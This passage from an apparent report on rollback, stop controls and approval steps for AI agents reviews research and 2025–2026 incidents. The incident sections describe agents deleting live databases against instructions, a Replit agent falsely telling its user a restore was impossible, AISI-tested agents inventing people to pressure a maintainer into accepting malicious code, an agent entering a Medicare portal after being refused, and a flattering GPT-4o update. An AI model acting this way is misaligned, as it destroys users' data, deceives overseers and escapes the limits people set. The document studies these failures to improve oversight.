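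Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, showed a related fault. A commit in Git records a set of changes, and the usual undo command moves the project back by one commit. That worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a colleague had committed since, the command removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. If the agent had committed while merging two versions of a project, undoing the commit restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. Waghmare and Sufi had labeled the commit tool R1, but concluded that the label needs a condition.

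They found similar problems in SQLite, a small database program. Deleting a table that an agent had created usually returned the database to its starting state. But if a colleague had added a row in the meantime, the deletion destroyed that row too. With one kind of table, deletion left behind an empty internal table that SQLite had used to number rows.

A rollback command could not undo the agent's updates to existing data because the agent's tool committed each update before it returned. The researchers therefore saved the old value before each update and wrote it back only if the field still contained the agent's value. This restored the target and preserved a colleague's change to another row. If the colleague had changed the same row, the procedure left the newer value alone and somebody would have had to decide what to do.

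Some actions can't be classed simply as reversible or irreversible. After closing a browser tab, the researchers could reopen it and recover unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers. A page that saved every keystroke locally kept the text even if someone opened its address in a new tab instead of reopening the closed one.

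The tests use carefully chosen examples with invented data. The colleague always finished editing before the restore began, so the tests don't cover two people writing at the same time. Waghmare and Sufi did not measure how long the restores took.

### Choosing a version to continue from

Zhang and Liu set four requirements to keep an agent from resuming from work that has already failed a check, such as the rejected edit in their document example. A system must identify which saved states are fit to reuse, decide whether and how to continue, carry out that decision, and keep evidence while limiting repeated attempts.

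One engineering test compared software that restores the newest checkpoint with software that restores the newest *approved* one. In 4 of 16 scripted scenarios, the newest checkpoint contained rejected work, and the first program restored it every time. Yet every restore reproduced its checkpoint exactly, and every final result passed its check after repair. A repeat of the comparison used 20 pairs of real files containing AI-written text. The first program started from the rejected version in all 20 pairs and the second in none, and all 40 repaired files passed.

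The starting point could matter even when the finished file passes the final checks, because the checks in the file experiment looked only for a particular phrase, heading, citation or number. A rejected edit might contain another mistake that survives the repair. Zhang and Liu do not show that this happened, so their result supports recording which version the software chose but does not establish a practical benefit.

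When a scripted task failed at its second, fourth or eighth step, starting over required two, four or eight extra actions, while restoring a checkpoint required one. Both programs that restored checkpoints did equally well because they chose the same checkpoint in these cases. The experiment saved a checkpoint after every successful step and did not count the overhead of saving.

Zhang and Liu also tested when a system should refuse to continue. They ran 18 cases twice each. Continuing was the right decision in a third of them. In the others, either the evidence for every saved state had expired or an unresolved action outside the system made it unsafe to continue. Their software decided correctly in all 36 runs, which shows that it followed the rules they had given it. In a separate attack, a tampered component caused a change that the rules did not allow. An independently stored copy of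 the rules exposed the violation afterwards, but nothing prevented or reversed the change.

### Snapshots before destructive actions

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes rollback as a second line of defence in case an attacker controls the agent. The agent can only propose actions. A separate process checks each one, and before a destructive action it saves a snapshot of whatever the action will change. The agent cannot alter the snapshot, and the user can restore it with a command.

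Fokou writes that no action within the system's control is then "truly irreversible". That depends on how long the snapshots last. By default, the software keeps at most 100 snapshots, for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest whenever there are more than 100, each snapshot would last only about four hours with an agent that makes 600 destructive changes a day. The snapshot needed to undo the Okafor deletion, which the firm discovered on day 12, would already be gone. The principle also covers database writes, but the description of the working software mentions snapshots only for files and configuration.

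The evaluation measured how well the system blocks actions, and reported no restores. In its default configuration, the software blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The three attacks that got through were the deletion of a temporary file, a message to an outside web address, and a command that lists a computer's environment variables, which often include passwords. A snapshot might have helped with the deletion, but it could not have recalled the message or reversed the exposure of a password.

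Fokou accepts that the system cannot reverse effects outside it, and recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible external actions. Fokou's software refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes. Waghmare and Sufi suggest much the same approval requirement for R4, so both designs keep an approval step for actions that rollback cannot undo.

### Learning in a world with a free undo

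*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) uses rollback during training. It adds two features to Q-learning, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier. One estimates how likely the agent is to get back to where it was before each action, much as relative reachability does for a wider range of states. The other returns the agent to its previous position when an action turns out much worse than expected.

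They tested the method in two small benchmark environments. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid of 48 squares beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 per fall. In Taxi, it collects and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid, losing 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. The averages below come from 100,000 episodes:

| | Ordinary Q-learning | Both features | Rollback only | Estimate only |
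|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking: falls | 2.21 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.38 |
| CliffWalking: score | −400 | −180 | −175 | −428 |
| Taxi: illegal moves | 110 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 112 |
| Taxi: score | −1,653 | −567 | −552 | −1,686 |

Rollback accounts for all of the improvement. The estimate of reversibility made the results slightly worse, with or without rollback.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the penalty for an undo. The published averages match a calculation that deducts no points for a move the agent takes back. In Taxi, the agent with both features rolled back 111.5 moves per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal moves the ordinary agent made. It probably kept attempting such moves and taking them back. If each rollback had carried a penalty of about 9.7 points, nearly that of an illegal move, the agent's advantage would have disappeared. In CliffWalking, where it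 rolled back only 3.4 moves per episode, the break-even penalty is about 64 points.

A simulator can return an agent to its previous square instantly and exactly, but no such operation can undo a warehouse robot dropping a box of glasses. The experiment supports letting agents practise in environments where rollback is easy, but it provides little evidence about agents that work with real customers or equipment.

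### Agents that remember and modify themselves

Zhai and colleagues claim that software can always cut back an agent's internal state. This fits an agent whose only memory is the current conversation, but other agents store lessons for later tasks, write new tools for themselves or update the underlying model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers on these and related systems.

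The records agent might conclude from the Okafor merge that two people with the same initial and address are always duplicates. It might then save this as a rule, build the rule into a clean-up script and share the script with the agent that handles invoices. Restoring the daughter's record would not remove the rule or the script. Even if the firm found and deleted the saved rule, the script would go on merging people's records.

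Chen and colleagues point out that proving an attack is easier than proving a recovery, because one successful route shows that an attack works, while a recovery has to address every place where the bad influence could become active again. In the work they reviewed, they found little evidence on repairing those places or on whether a problem returns once the agent resumes learning. A test that ends when the harmful action stops would not detect a relapse.

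The firm could restore the agent's entire memory from the day before the mistake, but it would lose every useful lesson learned since. To remove only the bad rule and whatever came from it, the firm would need a record of which memory led to which script. If the agent has updated its model, there may be no separate entry to delete, and the firm would have to restore an earlier version of the model.

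### Changes that a backup cannot reverse

The clearest limit on rollback is disclosure, such as sending a daughter's purchase history to her mother. Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the message.

A payment can sometimes be offset by a second payment that returns the money, but the second payment is a separate transaction with its own risks. The recipient may refuse to return the money or may already have spent it. If an agent empties a customer's account and her rent payment fails, she may still face a late fee even if she gets the full amount back a week later.

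Backups can also fail because they are incomplete, too old or stored where the agent can delete them, or because nobody knows the password. In the example of 100 harmful actions, the firm noticed 72 reversible ones in time and reversed them all. If one restore in ten had failed, the firm would have reversed about 65, leaving about 35 unreversed instead of 28.

Late detection interacts with the time limit on backups. Suppose that each day the firm discovers 5 percent of the wrong deletions it has not yet found. Within 30 days it will find

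1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 percent

of them, and within 60 days about 95 percent. Doubling the retention period would cut the permanent losses from 21 to 5 in every hundred. It would not shorten the time that the affected customers spend without their accounts, and the firm would have to store deleted personal data for longer.

### What a convincing recovery test would measure

A restore function that passes a functional test of the kind ISO/IEC describe might still take two days or need an administrator who is on holiday. For the firm with the records agent, a better test would delete and alter a varied set of invented customers' records at unannounced times during normal work, then measure the recovery.

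**Restoration time** should run from the agent's action until the record is back and other systems are using it again. It includes noticing the error, finding the right backup and deciding to use it, which may take much longer than the restore itself. The firm can compare this time with a real deadline, such as the next delivery run.

A rollback test should measure how much data is lost. If a firm backs up its database every night and has no log of later changes, a restore loses half a day's changes on average and almost a full day's at worst. The tester should count missing or altered fields, not just check that each record exists.

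A rollback test should measure whether restoring the records preserves later work. Between the mistake and the restore, other staff should change some of the same records and some unrelated ones, and the tester should count how many of their changes survive. A procedure that stops for a person to resolve a conflict has protected the later work but has not yet completed the recovery, so the tester should record the two results in separate columns.

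The supervisor on duty should carry out the restore with her own login, to test whether it succeeds with the authority she actually has. If she has to telephone a database administrator, the wait for an answer counts as part of the restore time. If the agent works at night or on weekends, some tests should take place then.

As in the driver tests, 59 successes out of 59 would support a success rate of at least 95 percent, but only if the trials resemble the mistakes the agent is likely to make. The firm should also separately report the actions it could compensate for but not undo, including what each one cost and whether the customer accepted the remedy.

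## Incident reports: what was stopped, what was restored, what was lost

In a real incident, people have to notice that an agent has gone wrong, stop it and recover what they can, without a tester standing by. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 had very different outcomes. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database. Another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive real people online. An OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

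| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | AISI, July 2026 | Medicare, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a person in the process? | A user gave instructions, but nobody approved the deletion | Nobody approved the deletion | An outside programmer had to approve the agent's code | Nobody approved the access |
| Who noticed, and when? | The user, apparently the same day | The firm, within about a day | The programmer, on reading the code; AISI, up to three days after the first action | OpenAI, about eight weeks later |
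| Could anyone stop the agent? | Not before it had deleted the data | No, the deletion took seconds | Yes, within an hour of the alert | Not in time |
| What did people restore? | The database | All the data, according to the hosting company | Nothing needed restoring, but AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left online | Nothing; the agency took the portal offline |
| What could nobody restore? | The user's time | The days without booking records | Messages that real people had already received | The secrecy of the files |

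### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had told it not to change anything. The agent deleted his live database, then told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. His posts about the deletion and the recovery, which The Stack and LatestLY reproduce, are both dated 18 July 2025.

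A Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) said that checkpoints reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it ruled out a restore. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback included database changes. The company has since made the agent search that documentation. Fortune (2025) reported that chief executive Amjad Masad also announced better rollback, automatic separation of test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also promised Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV.

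The software engineer Jack Vanlightly points out that Lemkin recovered his data only because he ignored the agent's advice. The earlier comparison of rollback and approval assumed that anyone who notices a mistake in time will try to reverse it. A user who believed the agent might have rebuilt the database by hand even though a good copy existed. Firms should therefore keep restore instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent.

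In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes how a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the firm's live database and its attached backups with a single request to Railway, the firm's hosting company. The agent had been working on a task in a test environment, but its credentials allowed far more than that task needed.

Crane wrote his account before the recovery, so it makes the outcome look worse than it was. Railway's Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data" back. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes. The evidence that the restore was complete comes from the two companies' own statements, though PocketOS would have had good reason to complain if anything had been missing. It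 is less clear which copy Railway used. The deletion had made the customer's own backups appear unavailable, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site.

Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restore took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). But Crane announced the restore one to three days after the deletion, depending on which reports have the dates right. Most of the delay apparently came from reaching somebody who could carry it out. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, describes a 30-hour crisis for the firm and its customers. A Particle News summary, which is a weaker source, adds that staff rebuilt bookings from payment receipts and emails.

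That month, another Railway customer asked in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost* for data deleted on 13 April through the same interface that the PocketOS agent used. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether an AI agent made the deletion, or whether Railway could have used a disaster backup to reverse it. But the different responses suggest that PocketOS's recovery may have depended partly on the publicity.

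As a remedy, Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message. Railway instead extended its existing 48-hour delay for deletions customers made on its website to cover requests from software, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

Either measure might have saved the PocketOS database. A text message about deleting it would have been unusual enough to attract attention, unlike the routine requests that users of coding agents mostly approve. The 48-hour delay would have worked because a missing database stops a business almost immediately. Less conspicuous mistakes take longer to find. If a firm discovers 5 percent of its remaining wrong deletions each day, as in the earlier example, a two-day window saves only about 10 percent of them. The Okafor record, which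 the supervisor restored on day 12, would have been lost.

### A reviewer who refused

AISI evaluates advanced AI models for the British government. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents acted outside the exercise in 10 of these runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

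In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent invented several people to press for approval, but the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm.

This is good evidence that an approval step can stop a harmful action. But the maintainer was in a better position than most people who approve an agent's requests. They had not given the agent its task, gained nothing from its success and were looking at a stranger's code. By contrast, someone who has asked an agent to finish a job wants it done and may already have approved fifty steps. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

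The case also exposes a weakness that the approval experiments did not test, because nobody put pressure on their reviewers. An agent that can invent supporters may be able to persuade a reviewer who would have caught an ordinary mistake.

AISI stopped the agents quickly once it knew there was a problem. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents' actions had begun as early as 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring rather than monitoring built for the exercise. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen and tightening limits on internet access.

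Stopping the runs could not undo the messages already sent. AISI and GitHub, the platform that hosts the software project, removed what the agents had left there and notified the users the agents had contacted, which is closer to compensation than to restoration.

The 10 runs out of 122 are not a general failure rate, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe the intended solution was impossible. AISI cannot yet establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It plans an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Scientific American covered the incident but could not interview AISI's staff, so the institute's own account remains the main source.

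### Files that nobody can take back

The Medicare incident took place on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After some official sources refused its requests, the agent got into the Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files.

OpenAI discovered this only in August, when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November 2026:

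| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the incident internally | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI could have stopped its agent and Services Australia could have closed the portal, but for eight weeks neither knew there was a reason to. OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for a day and a half. The agency's staff took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

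Nobody could reverse this disclosure, but the loss seems to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's description of the files may have changed, however. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, relays a later OpenAI post and lists credentials among what the agent retrieved. An agency can replace an exposed password, but it has no reason to do so until somebody tells it about the exposure.

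In that later post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had handled its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He now thinks it is better to share partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The government is investigating why its systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

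Searching for such incidents months later is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. It has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. One of them runs a fire-history service for the state of New South Wales. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* reports that an OpenAI model gathered unpublished statistics from that service, probably also in June. OpenAI told officials in October.

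### How much harm an agent does before it halts

Even a perfect stop button limits harm only from the moment it takes effect. If an agent takes *a* harmful actions per minute, the number it completes before it halts is roughly

*N* = *a*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃),

where *t*₁ is the time somebody needs to notice the problem, *t*₂ the time to decide what to do, and *t*₃ the time the stop takes to work.

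Suppose that the customer-records agent starts deleting current customers at a rate of 20 a minute, and that its changes take effect immediately. The supervisor checks the log once an hour, so she finds the problem after 30 minutes on average. She needs five minutes to decide, and the stop takes one minute. By then the agent has deleted 20 × 36 = 720 records. Different improvements help by very different amounts:

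| Arrangement | Minutes before the halt | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 36 | 720 |
| The stop works instantly | 35 | 700 |
| The supervisor decides in one minute | 32 | 640 |
| She checks the log every ten minutes | 11 | 220 |
| Software halts the agent at the 50th deletion | 2.5 | 50 |

A functional test of the stop button would measure only *t*₃, which accounts for 20 of the 720 deletions. The supervisor's attention matters far more. If she overlooked the problem at half of her hourly checks, she would take an extra hour on average to notice it, and the agent would delete 1,920 records. The automatic limit does not depend on her attention, but it would also interrupt a legitimate clean-up of 60 old accounts.

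An approval step reduces the damage in this example even if the clerk never refuses anything, because it slows the agent down. If she spends 16 seconds on each request, the agent can delete at most 135 records in 36 minutes. A rate limit in the software would have the same effect without using the clerk's time.

Delaying the deletions also helps. If the system holds each change for *h* minutes, and people need *T* minutes in total to stop the agent and cancel the pending changes, only *a*(*T* − *h*) changes take effect, or none if *T* is shorter than *h*. With a one-hour hold, the supervisor who needs 36 minutes would lose no records. If she needed 96 minutes, 720 deletions would go through, and she would have to restore those records.

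The longer people take to notice a problem, the less stopping and restoring can achieve, because the agent keeps acting and backups get closer to expiry. In the AISI exercise, the agents had up to three days to act and staff then needed one hour to stop them, so a faster stop would have made almost no difference.

The formula fails when a single action does all the harm. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, and even someone who reacted as quickly as drivers in takeover studies could hardly have understood the request and cancelled it in time. Reading a confidential file can take less than a second. For such actions, a firm has to rely on narrower permissions, a confirmation step or, for the database, a copy the agent cannot reach.

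### Withdrawing a model or pausing its training

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop or replace it for every user at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the sequence in a post the following month. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its evaluations and a trial with users looked good. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The testers' review was part of the release process, but it did not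 stop the update. The rollback removed the update after several days of use, but could not reverse anything users had done on the model's advice in the meantime.

Pausing training is a different kind of stop because it keeps a model from becoming more capable while a problem remains unsolved. OpenAI did this twice after about 700 of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

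The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

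These pauses show that a large developer can interrupt its own work, at least for weeks. They are weaker evidence that it will do so whenever it should, because OpenAI chose when to pause and set its own condition for resuming. Pausing also could not undo the attack on Hugging Face.

None of this works once a model's weights are public. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. The developer can remove the download and release a corrected version, but it cannot delete other people's copies or force anyone to install the correction. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta announced it for approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the material, but copies continued to circulate.

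Publishing a model's weights gives each user more control over their own copy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can stop it or return to an earlier version without asking the developer. But if somebody discovers that the model is dangerous, no single organisation can stop all the copies. The developer therefore has to check the model before publication, while it can still withhold the weights.

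### What incident reports leave out

Nobody can estimate the success rate of rollback by counting news stories, because people publicise failures much more readily than recoveries. A firm that restores a deleted table in ten minutes has little reason to write about it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that agents delete 1,000 databases by mistake and that firms restore 950 of them. If 1 percent of the recoveries and 80 percent of the permanent losses become public, the public record will contain about 10 recoveries and 40 losses. A reader would conclude that four in five deletions are permanent, when the true share is one in twenty.

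Approval steps have the same problem. When a reviewer refuses a harmful request, the incident usually ends there and nobody reports it. The AISI case became public because AISI was investigating everything else the agents had done. Reports about approval are therefore weak evidence of how often reviewers prevent harm, and they tend to omit harmful approvals that nobody notices.

Even a published entry may be wrong about the outcome. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in an AI incident monitor, says that the deletion led to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin had recovered the data at least a day before the entry's date. A researcher counting such entries would record a successful restore as a loss. The AI Incident Database correctly notes that Railway helped recover PocketOS's data, but reports in its collection disagree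 about the day of the deletion.

Most of the detailed accounts also come from organisations with an interest in how they look. Railway described its own failure and its own solution, as did OpenAI and AISI. These accounts are valuable because only the organisations had the logs, but they do not show whether the new safeguards work. Replit's separation of databases and Railway's 48-hour delay are sensible responses to those incidents, but an outsider would have to test them to learn whether they would help in future ones.

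Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI says it would welcome such a rule. The rule would reveal more failures, but only those that somebody detects. To learn how well approval and rollback work, regulators would also need firms to record the requests their staff refuse, the restores they attempt, including those that go smoothly, and how long each restore takes.
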